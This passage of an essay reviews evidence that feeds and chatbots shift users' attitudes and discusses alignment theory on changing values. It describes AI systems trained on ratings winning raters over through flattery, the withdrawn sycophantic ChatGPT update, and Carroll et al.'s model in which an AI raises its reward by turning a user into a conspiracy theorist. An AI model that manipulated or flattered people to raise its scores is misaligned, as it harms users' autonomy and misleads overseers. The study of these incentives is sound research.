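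In this simulation the main danger is that the AI keeps people as they were. If circumstances change at a steady rate and we ignore the influence of friends, a person's values lag behind by:

lag in steps = (1 + α / λ) / w

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of her, and *w* is how quickly she adapts. With the default settings of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. If α rises to 0.5, the lag is 120 steps. Faster updating by the assistant shortens the lag. A lag is a problem only if the change is for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that holding on to old values could protect people, for example when a society starts to give up human rights.

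In their model, groups with different circumstances can also grow alike when people follow their friends much more than their own experience. The personal assistants don't cause this, because in stable circumstances each assistant's picture of its user becomes accurate and the assistant stops shifting her values. But if developers give all the assistants the same values, the groups become more alike even without much influence from friends.

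A frozen copy of a person's values would therefore have different effects in the two simulations. The assistant in the DeepMind model pulls a person towards everything she used to value, in the old proportions, so a frozen copy would keep her values as they were. The AI in Mitelut and colleagues' simulation promotes only the option she values most. If someone likes noodles on six evenings out of ten, an app that suggests them on six evenings reinforces the variety she already has. An app that suggests her favourite every evening pushes her towards noodles on all ten, even if its picture of her tastes is just as accurate.

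## What recommender systems and chatbots have changed in their users

Researchers have randomly assigned people to different versions of a feed or chatbot and compared the groups afterwards. Most of these trials measured behaviour, such as time spent on an app, or attitudes, meaning opinions for or against a particular policy, person or group. An attitude is narrower than a value and can change while the value behind it stays the same.

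Many of the effects are measured in standard deviations, which compare a change with how much people normally differ from one another. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people past about five of them.

### Changing the feed during an election

Before the 2020 American election, academics ran several experiments with Meta on Facebook and Instagram. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*) replaced the usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. More than 20,000 users of each platform took part for three months. People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy posts, but their political attitudes didn't change significantly.

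*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another three-month trial, with 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, the researchers cut the share of posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54 to 36 per cent. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

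The people who saw fewer like-minded posts for three months became more likely to click on, like or share the ones they did see. This may be because their taste for such posts persisted, or because Facebook kept showing them the ones that interested them most.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, tested six weeks of account deactivation in a trial of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Deactivation made people less politically active, mainly online, but its effects on polarisation were close to zero. A smaller four-week trial before the 2018 elections, also led by Hunt Allcott, found that leaving Facebook made people's views on policy less polarised, so even leaving a platform completely has had mixed results.

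The 2020 trials were large and careful, but most of the people whose feeds they changed had used these platforms for years, and many had already made up their minds about the election. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its usual feed around the election to limit misinformation. As a result, the comparison group in the trial of newest-first feeds did not see Facebook's usual feed for part of the study.

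### Switching an algorithm on

An experiment on the social network X suggests that switching an algorithm on can affect users' opinions differently from switching it off. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Of those who switched, 41 per cent had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people who were already using it changed none of these opinions.

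Gauthier and colleagues think this happened because the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, whose posts they kept seeing after it was switched off. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and people who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. If they are right, Facebook's algorithm may have influenced people even though switching it off had little effect.

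The influence would also last without any change in a person's values, because the feed would have changed her surroundings, which would maintain her new opinions. The American panel surveys suggested something similar, since lasting changes were more common in habits that other people help maintain.

However, the researchers didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Only about a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed before the trial, and people who choose it may react differently to the same posts. The algorithm affected opinions on current issues, but switching it on or off had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

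Hostility towards the other party can change if researchers target it directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 American users of X install a browser extension that rearranged their feeds for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw far fewer of these posts ended the week feeling 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

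Piccardi and colleagues point out that hostility between American parties took about three years to rise by a similar amount. But two degrees is a small change for one person, and the final survey came the day after the trial, so we don't know whether the change lasted. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants didn't notice that the extension had affected what they saw on X.

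### What people watch, hear and do

Recommendations change behaviour more reliably than attitudes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, some participants received balanced recommendations, and others received recommendations in which three out of every four videos took the same political side as the last one they had watched. The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed, but had no detectable effect on their views on gun control or the minimum wage. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments are a weak test of whether recommendations change people gradually.

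In 2020, David Holtz and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 800,000 subscribers to Spotify, a music and podcast service. Some were recommended podcasts based on their own listening, and others were recommended podcasts popular with people of similar age and background. Personalised recommendations increased podcast listening by 29 per cent but reduced the variety of what each person listened to by 11.5 per cent. Variety across all listeners rose by about 6 per cent, because different people heard different things.

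The personalised group also made different choices in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't altered. This hints that the recommendations changed people's preferences or habits as well as what they were shown. However, the trial was short, and people may have listened to a narrower range of podcasts because they had found the ones they liked.

In 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether phone use is habit-forming. In a study of about 2,000 Americans, they paid some participants to spend less time on social media, video and web browsing for three weeks. Participants who were paid cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used their phones 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group. The temporary cut seems to have weakened the habit, so heavier use would presumably strengthen it.

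The researchers also gave some people a tool for setting their own daily time limits. This group used these apps 16 per cent less over twelve weeks, although nobody paid them to. From these results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. These people still had a standard for how they wanted to spend their time but were failing to meet it. Anyone who judged their values only by the hours they spent on their phones would wrongly conclude that they had lost it.

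### Chatbots that argue a case

Chatbots have shifted attitudes much more than feeds have, at least in the short term. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. The conversations persuaded people considerably more than a written message. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, about two-fifths of the immediate effect remained. Training or instructing models to be more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

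Opinions of well-known politicians were harder to change. Also in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported that before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. One arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved around 10 points.

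Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, in which 6,923 people had almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first experiment, AI changed people's agreement with British policy proposals by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had been paid to research them for about eight hours. Coaching from the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

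In September 2026, the researchers followed up with participants from the three attitude experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

This looks like a restoring force, though it may act only weakly on the last part of the effect. If the effect had kept fading at the rate in the 2025 study, losing three-fifths of what remained each month, only about 1 per cent would have been left after five months. In the other study, about 15 per cent was left after five to ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change disappears quickly and a small part may last.

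A small lasting effect matters more if people have many such conversations. Ten conversations that each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points would add up to 19 points if their effects were independent, but the tenth might only repeat the arguments of the first. The follow-up didn't test regular persuasion over months, so it can't show whether the effects add up.

### Whether a changed opinion means a changed value

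The debating experiments also suggest that the AI persuaded people partly by making many checkable claims, about 37 in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

This pattern suggests that the AI mostly changed what people believed about the facts, or impressed them with how much there was to say for one side. Neither requires a change in values. Suppose the woman with the delivery app refuses to eat animals because she objects to making them suffer. If a chatbot convinces her that oysters can't feel pain, she may start ordering them, but she is still applying the same value. If she later learns that the claim was false, she will probably stop.

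To show that a chatbot had changed someone's values, researchers would have to find changes on issues the chatbot hadn't discussed. Someone who had stopped caring about animals, for example, would also be less bothered by battery farms, fur and a neglected dog next door. A lasting change of opinion isn't enough, because people can change their opinions without changing their values. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that after people talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they endorsed, their belief in it fell by about a fifth, and the effect had not faded two months later. But those people had learned that some of their beliefs were probably false, and may have cared about the truth as much as before.

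Actions are better evidence that people care, but a single action isn't enough either. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. People who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more on average than a comparison group, while people who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered another chance to donate and could detect neither effect.

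### Assistants that finish the sentence

A writing assistant can influence opinions without arguing for anything. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had set it to favour one side. Its users wrote more in favour of that side, and a survey afterwards found their opinions had moved the same way. In two later experiments with 2,582 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found similar shifts on other social issues. Most participants didn't notice the bias, and warning them about it didn't reduce the effect.

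As in the choice-blindness experiments, people may adopt a view partly because they have seen themselves express it. But the surveys came soon after the writing, so they don't show how long the new opinions lasted.

Assistants can also make people's work more alike. In 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in which 293 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with these ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another. In 2025, Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues compared writing by 118 people in India and the United States. An assistant's suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. The assistant tended to suggest pizza when people wrote about a favourite food and Christmas when they wrote about a favourite holiday.

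Spotify's personalised podcasts narrowed each person's range and made listeners differ more from each other. A writing assistant that offers everyone similar suggestions can have the opposite effect, giving each writer an idea she wouldn't have had while making writers as a group less varied. In the Google DeepMind simulation, groups also grew more alike when all the assistants had the same values. A society could therefore lose variety even if every member gained some.

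The loss of variety might last after people stop using the assistant. Qinghan Liu and colleagues had 61 Chinese college students do creative tasks for several days, some with ChatGPT. These students were more creative while they had ChatGPT and returned to their usual level without it, but their ideas were still more similar to each other's 30 days after the experiment. This may be the closest anyone has come to showing a lasting loss, but the sample was small, and the students might just have remembered some of ChatGPT's ideas. In any case, people who write similar stories may still care about very different things.

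### Chatbots that offer company

Few trials expose people to the same AI system every day for weeks. In one that did, researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They adjusted the chatbot's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and encouraged users to form a relationship with it.

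In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But people who talked to a warm version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were about 6 points keener on future AI companionship. A separate group who talked to the chatbot only once showed no such effect a month later.

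Psychologists distinguish *liking* something (enjoying it) from *wanting* it (feeling driven to seek it out). In addiction, people can want something more and more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues think they found a mild form of this. They classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the AI more but liking it less over the month.

That share is less worrying than it sounds. Overall, 68 per cent of participants wanted the AI more and 41 per cent liked it less, so about 28 per cent would have shown both changes by chance if the two were unrelated. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence. Over one month, the warm versions led about one more person in every 23 to want the AI more while liking it less than the cold versions did, which is a small effect.

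The trial also found no detectable difference between warm and cold versions in their effects on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social connection. People gained nothing measurable from a companion they increasingly wanted, but there was also no sign that it had replaced their friends. A new preference for AI company can grow without weakening a person's need for human company or how much she values it.

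Another four-week trial, by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues in 2025, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT. Those who used it most were lonelier and socialised less by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot, so this part of the result doesn't show that heavy use caused either difference.

### What people delegate in real conversations

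Outside experiments, some people let a chatbot make judgements for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the team used Claude models to classify the conversations instead of reading them themselves. They looked for conversations that could lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Like Schwartz, they took values to be principles that guide a person across many situations.

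Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, and severe delegation of moral judgements was even rarer. But moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some, the chatbot wrote out full romantic messages, which people seem to have sent almost unchanged. A few later regretted this because the messages hadn't sounded like them.

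The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. They found no case in which the chatbot had distorted someone's value judgements.

The figures from Sharma and colleagues aren't strong evidence that chatbots never change their users' values. The researchers looked for signs such as regret, but people who regret following a chatbot's advice still hold the values it went against, so this method could miss people whose values had changed to match the advice. The researchers also examined one conversation at a time, so they couldn't detect someone gradually caring about fewer things. They consider their figures a likely lower limit.

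In a separate set of conversations that people had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. These potentially harmful conversations seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of people who left ratings may have changed.

### What the trials could have missed

The table compares the main randomised trials. The attitudes they measured were towards particular issues, groups or products, and the outcomes described here do not include values in the strict sense.

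| What researchers changed | Length | Effect on behaviour | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest-first feed on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | Much less time on the platforms | Not significant |
| Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook | 3 months | Fewer likes and clicks on such posts in total | Less than 0.12 standard deviations |
| Algorithmic feed on X | 7 weeks | More use, more conservative accounts followed | 0.12 standard deviations |
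| Hostile political posts on X | 7 days | Not significant | 2.1 to 2.5 degrees out of 100 |
| Slanted video recommendations | 15 to 30 minutes | Different videos watched | Not detectable |
| Personalised podcasts | Short trial | 29% more listening, 11.5% less variety | Not measured |
| Conversation with a persuasive AI | About 10 to 14 minutes | 21 pence more donated out of £1 | 12.9 points, then 1.9 after months |
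| Warm rather than cold chatbot | 4 weeks | No average difference in saying goodbye | 6 points keener on AI companionship |

Attempts to change one attitude, such as by arguing for a policy, usually succeeded. General changes to a feed changed attitudes much less. The depletion argument is about general influence over many years, which these trials were least able to test.

A short trial can miss a slow change, but we can't assume there is one. If the effect of X's algorithm kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 0.9 standard deviations in a year, which would transform American politics. But the effect could equally have reached its full size in the first week. Nyhan and colleagues say their design can't capture cumulative effects over years of using Facebook, and call for longer experiments and experiments with new users.

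Another difficulty is that both groups in a trial live in the same society. If Facebook has changed how politicians speak and what newspapers cover, someone who leaves it for six weeks still hears those politicians and reads those newspapers. The change affects both groups equally, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

Quitting a platform alone is also different from quitting when everyone else does. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But they would have paid $28 for the other students at their university to leave TikTok along with them, and $10 for Instagram. Many used the apps mainly because everyone else did. A trial that removes one person from TikTok measures what she loses by missing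 out, but not what her social life would be like if her friends left too.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by studying what happened when a technology reached a whole community at once. Between 2004 and 2006, Facebook opened to one American college after another. In 2022, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared surveys of students before and after it arrived, and found that their mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little* combines several trials on individuals and finds that deactivating Facebook improves well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. These studies measure how people feel, though, and people can become unhappier without valuing fewer things.

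Researchers have come closest to measuring one of the senses of depletion distinguished earlier, a loss of variety in what people choose and produce. Spotify's listeners heard a narrower range of podcasts, and people who wrote with AI produced more similar work. Both groups still had other options, since the other podcasts remained in the app and the writers could have ignored the suggestions. The trials didn't test whether people had stopped caring about things they used to care about, begun judging them by a cruder standard, or become less able to care about anything new.

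Researchers could test for some of these losses. They could give some Spotify listeners personalised recommendations for a year, then offer everyone in the trial the same varied selection and see whether the personalised group still chose a narrower range than the others. They could also ask people every year what they would miss if it disappeared. Such trials would be slow and expensive, and the companies would probably have replaced the systems being tested by the time the trials ended.

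## What changing values mean for AI built to follow them

Engineers can't put off building AI systems until trials like these are finished. They already train them on what people choose and say, which commits the engineers to some view of changing values even if they have never thought about it.

### Where the assumption enters

One way to learn what people want is to infer it from what they do, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. Engineers assume that a person usually picks the option she values most but sometimes slips. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the most common model, in which the probability of choosing an option *c* grows with its expected value to her, *U(c)*:

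P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

Here β describes how reliably a person picks the better option. Suppose the woman with the delivery app chooses only between noodles and curry, and β is 1. She orders noodles on 30 per cent of evenings in her first year and on 90 per cent in her second. By the formula, she valued curry 0.85 more than noodles in the first year and noodles 2.2 more than curry in the second. But she ordered noodles on 60 per cent of evenings over the two years, so a system that fits a single *U* to both years estimates a mild preference for noodles, worth 0.4, that she didn't have in either year.

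An engineer could describe her more accurately by letting *U* vary from year to year. The app would then need a rule for choosing which year's *U* to follow, and the formula doesn't contain one. It also doesn't show whether the app caused *U* to change.

Chatbot companies rely more on ratings, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a chatbot trained this way works from a snapshot of its raters' judgements, which doesn't update as its users and the world change.

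A rater also judges an answer only after it has influenced her, so her rating isn't independent of it. Carroll et al. argue that this can reward a chatbot for winning raters over with flattery, an air of authority or omissions. Something like this may have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

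However, Tan and colleagues think it is inaccurate to say that this method aligns a chatbot with users' preferences. Raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, and seldom say what they want for themselves. If so, the snapshot records a standard for good answers, which should go out of date more slowly than personal tastes do.

In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a third approach, coherent extrapolated volition, in which a powerful AI does what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. This allows values to change, but the extrapolation has to start from particular people's values at a particular time. If the woman would reach one conclusion starting from her values today and another starting from her values after a year with the app, the AI needs a reason to prefer one of them. The approach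 avoids this problem only if reflection would lead her to the same conclusion from both starting points, and nobody knows whether it would.

### An AI that scores better by changing Bob

Carroll et al. built a mathematical model to make this choice explicit. Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations, the actions open to the AI, the chances that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step and never changes.

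In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, a person's "cognitive state" covers anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, including her beliefs and moods. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change her state as well as the outside world. She can therefore score the same action differently at different times, and the designer has to decide which score counts.

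In the paper's main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at 100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he goes back to his old self. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0.

One natural design adds up Bob's score in each round as he gives it, much as a recommendation system adds up clicks. If the AI shows him conspiracy theories for *H* rounds, its total is:

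−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The AI scores 0 over two rounds and 800 over ten. Leaving Bob alone would have served him as he was, but it would have scored 0. The AI does better by changing him into someone who is easier to please. It judges his preferences correctly throughout, since he does enjoy the later material.

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Carroll et al. prove that, in a simple class of cases where influence is irreversible, an AI scored this way has an incentive to change the person if the change raises her average score in the long run and the AI plans far enough ahead. Over a long enough period, the gains outweigh any one-time loss, however large.

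We may feel sure that the original Bob should decide, yet many of us would side with the later self if the same numbers described a boy who hates his first piano lesson and loves every later one. Carroll et al. take this shift as a sign that the mathematics alone can't settle which influence is acceptable. Recording Bob's state of mind more fully wouldn't help, because the disagreement is about which self's judgement to use.

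### Eight answers and their costs

Carroll et al. compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement to use. The table gives each rule's score for showing Bob conspiracy theories for ten rounds. Leaving him alone scores 0 under every rule.

| Rule | Who judges | Score for influencing Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is in each round | 800 |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 |
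| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 |
| Natural-shifts reward | Bob as he would have become without the AI | −1,000 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob in each round, but the AI may not alter how he develops | Not allowed |
| Myopic reward | Bob in the current round only | −100 at once, so the AI never starts |
| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designer trusts | −1,000 or 1,000 |
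| ParetoUD | Every possible Bob, each with a veto | Not allowed |

Final reward is the most permissive rule. Asking people at the end is sensible because they often understand an experience better in hindsight. But an AI that can influence those people can get them to judge it favorably, so under this rule it would gain by converting Bob even if there were only one round.

Initial reward protects Bob, but only because he starts out with views that most of us prefer. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one and draw him back to those beliefs if he began to recover. Retraining it on his latest views wouldn't help, because he would ask for more of the same. Carroll et al. also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise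 have come to question them.

Judging outcomes by someone's original values can even push him away from those values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that follows this ambition gets him to become a poet. He then hates it and loses 10 points a round, but the AI keeps him writing because that is what he originally wanted. The natural-shifts rule has the same problem, because without the AI he would have kept the ambition. So does the privileged rule, if the designer decides to trust the values he held before he became a poet.

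The myopic rule leaves Bob alone because it never counts the later rewards, but it also creates an incentive for harmful influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it every time, while one that plans further ahead may not.

The two strictest rules prevent this kind of harm by ruling out nearly everything. Under constrained real-time reward, the person must develop exactly as she would have without the AI. An educational program that worked would break the rule. ParetoUD, short for "Pareto" and "unambiguous desirability", is more generous. It lets an AI change people as long as no version of them would rate the result below doing nothing:

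expected score of the AI's plan ≥ expected score of doing nothing, for every possible θ

Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. This would allow lessons that both the ignorant and the educated versions of a pupil approve of. But one version's objection is enough to block a plan, and in Bob's case the only plan left is to leave him alone.

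These cases are deliberately simple, and real people don't become conspiracy theorists after one video. The cases prove that each rule can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. The model also assumes that the designer knows exactly how Bob would react in every state and has a clear way to do nothing. A video site has no clear way to do nothing, since even a blank page or a list in date order affects what people watch. Carroll et al. are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

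### Gail's archery

The forum post *AI models inherently alter "human values"* illustrates the choice between old and new values with a more familiar example, a YouTube user named Gail. Before using YouTube, Gail likes archery, ukulele covers of video game music, and craft projects. An ideal recommender learns exactly what Gail likes about each one. To avoid a feedback loop, it ignores any interest Gail develops later.

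Three months later, Gail has joined an archery society and is about to compete in a tournament. She now finds the ukulele covers grating, but the recommender still offers them because it follows the tastes she had when she first used it. If it followed her current tastes instead, it would be following tastes that the archery videos it recommended helped to create.

These are the initial and real-time rules again. In the example, Gail still changed when the recommender's model of her was frozen, as Mitelut and colleagues also found in their simulation with a frozen copy. The post also claims that even random videos would have changed Gail, and that videos about lifelong interests create as much of a feedback loop as propaganda does.

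That goes too far. Every influence changes people a little, but Gail can see that the videos are about archery, can stop watching, and has gained a sport and some company. By the definitions used here, Gail's values have changed with little sign of depletion. Being tired of the ukulele could be satiation. It would be more worrying if Gail had also dropped the crafts and no longer wanted to try anything new.

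The post is more persuasive about systems that act for institutions. It argues that replacing a racially biased parole algorithm with a fairer one would also change people's moral views. People would trust the prison system more and be more inclined to think that anyone it kept locked up must be dangerous. The post offers no measurements, but this mechanism is plausible, and it depends on the algorithm being good.

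A commenter on the post brought up corrigibility, the idea of building AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. Corrigibility is worth having, but it protects people only as long as they still want to correct the systems or switch them off.

### Looking for values that stay put

The problem would be much smaller if some human values didn't change. The discussion of the 2023 paper opened with one version of this hope, the objection that agency is itself a human value and a good learner will protect it. But in the dynamic model, the wish to run one's own life is part of θ, so the AI can change it along with everything else. The objection works only if biology supplies a wish for real agency that influence can't weaken, or that recovers faster than influence can weaken it. The evidence on innate needs suggests a weaker wish than that, since people suffer when others control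 them but may be satisfied by trivial choices or a feeling of control.

The objection is stronger if the AI judges plans by people's current values. Someone who cares today about still making her own choices in ten years would reject a plan that gradually stopped her caring. An AI that served her current values would reject it too, even if biology set no limit on how far those values could change. But this is the initial-reward rule, so the AI would defend her current prejudices just as firmly.

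Ammann considered another reply, that only shallow or "instrumental" values change, while the fundamental or "terminal" ones behind them stay fixed. Tan and colleagues describe a technical version, in which the AI treats a change in a person's preferences as her learning what she wanted all along, and so aims to satisfy the preferences she would have if she were better informed.

This handles many ordinary changes well. If the woman stops ordering prawns because she learns they cause her rash, the app should follow her. But Tan and colleagues think it fails for what they call genuine value change, where someone's values drift, or she makes a commitment or has a transformative experience. Her later values aren't better informed than her earlier ones, so there is no underlying set of values for the AI to find.

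To set a limit, biology would have to provide terminal values that last a lifetime and are demanding enough to rule out poor substitutes. The values most likely to last, such as hunger or a response to cute faces, are easy to satisfy. If the woman ultimately wants pleasure, and noodles and videos supply it, an appeal to biology gives no reason to object when everything else disappears from her life.

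Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* looks for a fixed standard in the species instead of the individual. If evolution explains what people value, an AI could use that explanation to check what it learns from any one person. The advantage is that the AI couldn't improve its score by changing the standard, because a feed can alter what someone says she wants by next month but can't alter how her species evolved.

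Evolved dispositions can protect people only if they are specific enough to show when a life has become too narrow. The same human nature has produced monks, traders and soldiers, and a contented person who eats noodles and watches videos doesn't obviously violate it. It also includes a taste for sugar and a readiness to distrust strangers, so somebody has to choose which parts are worth protecting. An AI that overruled a nun because evolution favours having children would be badly paternalistic. Evolutionary psychology could still be useful as evidence. For instance, it could give a designer reason to think that an adult who never sees other people is probably not doing well, whatever she says.

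### Agency as a separate goal

Mitelut and colleagues would hold agency fixed by having the AI calculate it separately. Their formula has problems, including how it treats complete losses, but a better one would still need a definition of agency. In one case from Carroll et al., Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. Obeying her keeps an option open that night, while refusing respects her earlier decision about how to run her life and perhaps protects her health and so her future options. A rule to preserve Alice's agency could support either choice.

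Supporters of separate protection have suggested human rights as a working standard. Rights have some advantages over a score. Many set limits that a government may not cross for convenience, so an AI that treated them the same way couldn't keep trading away small amounts of freedom for speed. Rights are also public, and most countries have at least formally accepted them. They don't specify what people should like, so an AI that followed them would be unlikely to stop people's more specific values from changing.

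But the people who drafted these rights were mainly thinking of what states do to people by force. If a woman using an app gradually stops wanting to speak, vote or travel but remains free to do so, the app may not have violated any of them. The right to freedom of thought could cover some manipulation, though courts have rarely had to say where influence becomes a violation. As a minimum standard for AI, human rights would rule out the worst uses, but they offer much less protection against the gradual loss of values that the argument is about.

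Another suggestion is to have AI systems assess their own effects on people's agency. Developers can already ask a language model whether its reply would leave someone more dependent on it, and the model may identify effects that no formula includes. But it learned what "dependent" means from human writing and human ratings. If people come to regard heavy reliance on AI as normal, newer models will learn that from them. Because the system would be evaluating itself, a company would also need outside checks on actual users, such as testing whether they can still do a task without the assistant.

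### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Ammann, whose essays start from the premise that values are malleable, judges a change by how it came about and considers it more legitimate the more the person determined it herself. Designers can then go wrong by causing illegitimate changes, as when an AI converts Bob, or by preventing legitimate ones, as when an AI keeps Charlie in his unhealthy patterns.

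This sets a fixed standard for the process and leaves the outcome open, which suits many of the hard cases. The monk who tries monastic life for a year before making permanent vows easily meets the standard, although he ends up with fewer options. Gail probably meets it too, if Gail knew roughly why the archery videos kept appearing and could have looked elsewhere.

Self-determination is hard to measure, though. People who wrote with a biased assistant mostly didn't notice the bias, and presumably thought their new opinions were their own. Telling people about an influence and seeing whether they object is also a weak test, because those who learned about a preselected answer on a medical form usually kept it and didn't mind. And a regulator who rules a change illegitimate when the person is happy with it is overriding her. Ammann's distinction seems right to me as an aim, but Carroll et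 al. are also right that no one has turned it into a rule a machine could apply.

### The good assistant

Tan and colleagues conclude that a general-purpose assistant should be aligned with a shared ideal of what a good assistant does, rather than with preferences. The assistant would admit that it may not know what a person values. When she faces a hard choice, it would help her make an informed decision without claiming to know the best answer. It would give her lasting values some priority over her immediate requests, let those values change without manipulating them, and respect other people's values. Companies could train for this with methods they already use, by asking raters whether an answer meets the standard or by giving the AI written principles.

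The role stays fixed here, much as a doctor's duties don't change when a patient stops caring about his health. This answers part of Mitelut and colleagues' argument. If the woman loses interest in choosing for herself, an assistant that learns only from her will stop offering choices, but one that follows a public standard can keep offering them, because changes in her values can't lower that standard.

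If a whole population's values drifted, the standards an AI assistant is built to follow could change too. Tan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these standards, so a population that had come to value convenience over choice might agree on a more controlling assistant. That would take longer than changing one user's values, and critics would have time to object. Unlike a frozen set of values, negotiated standards can also improve.

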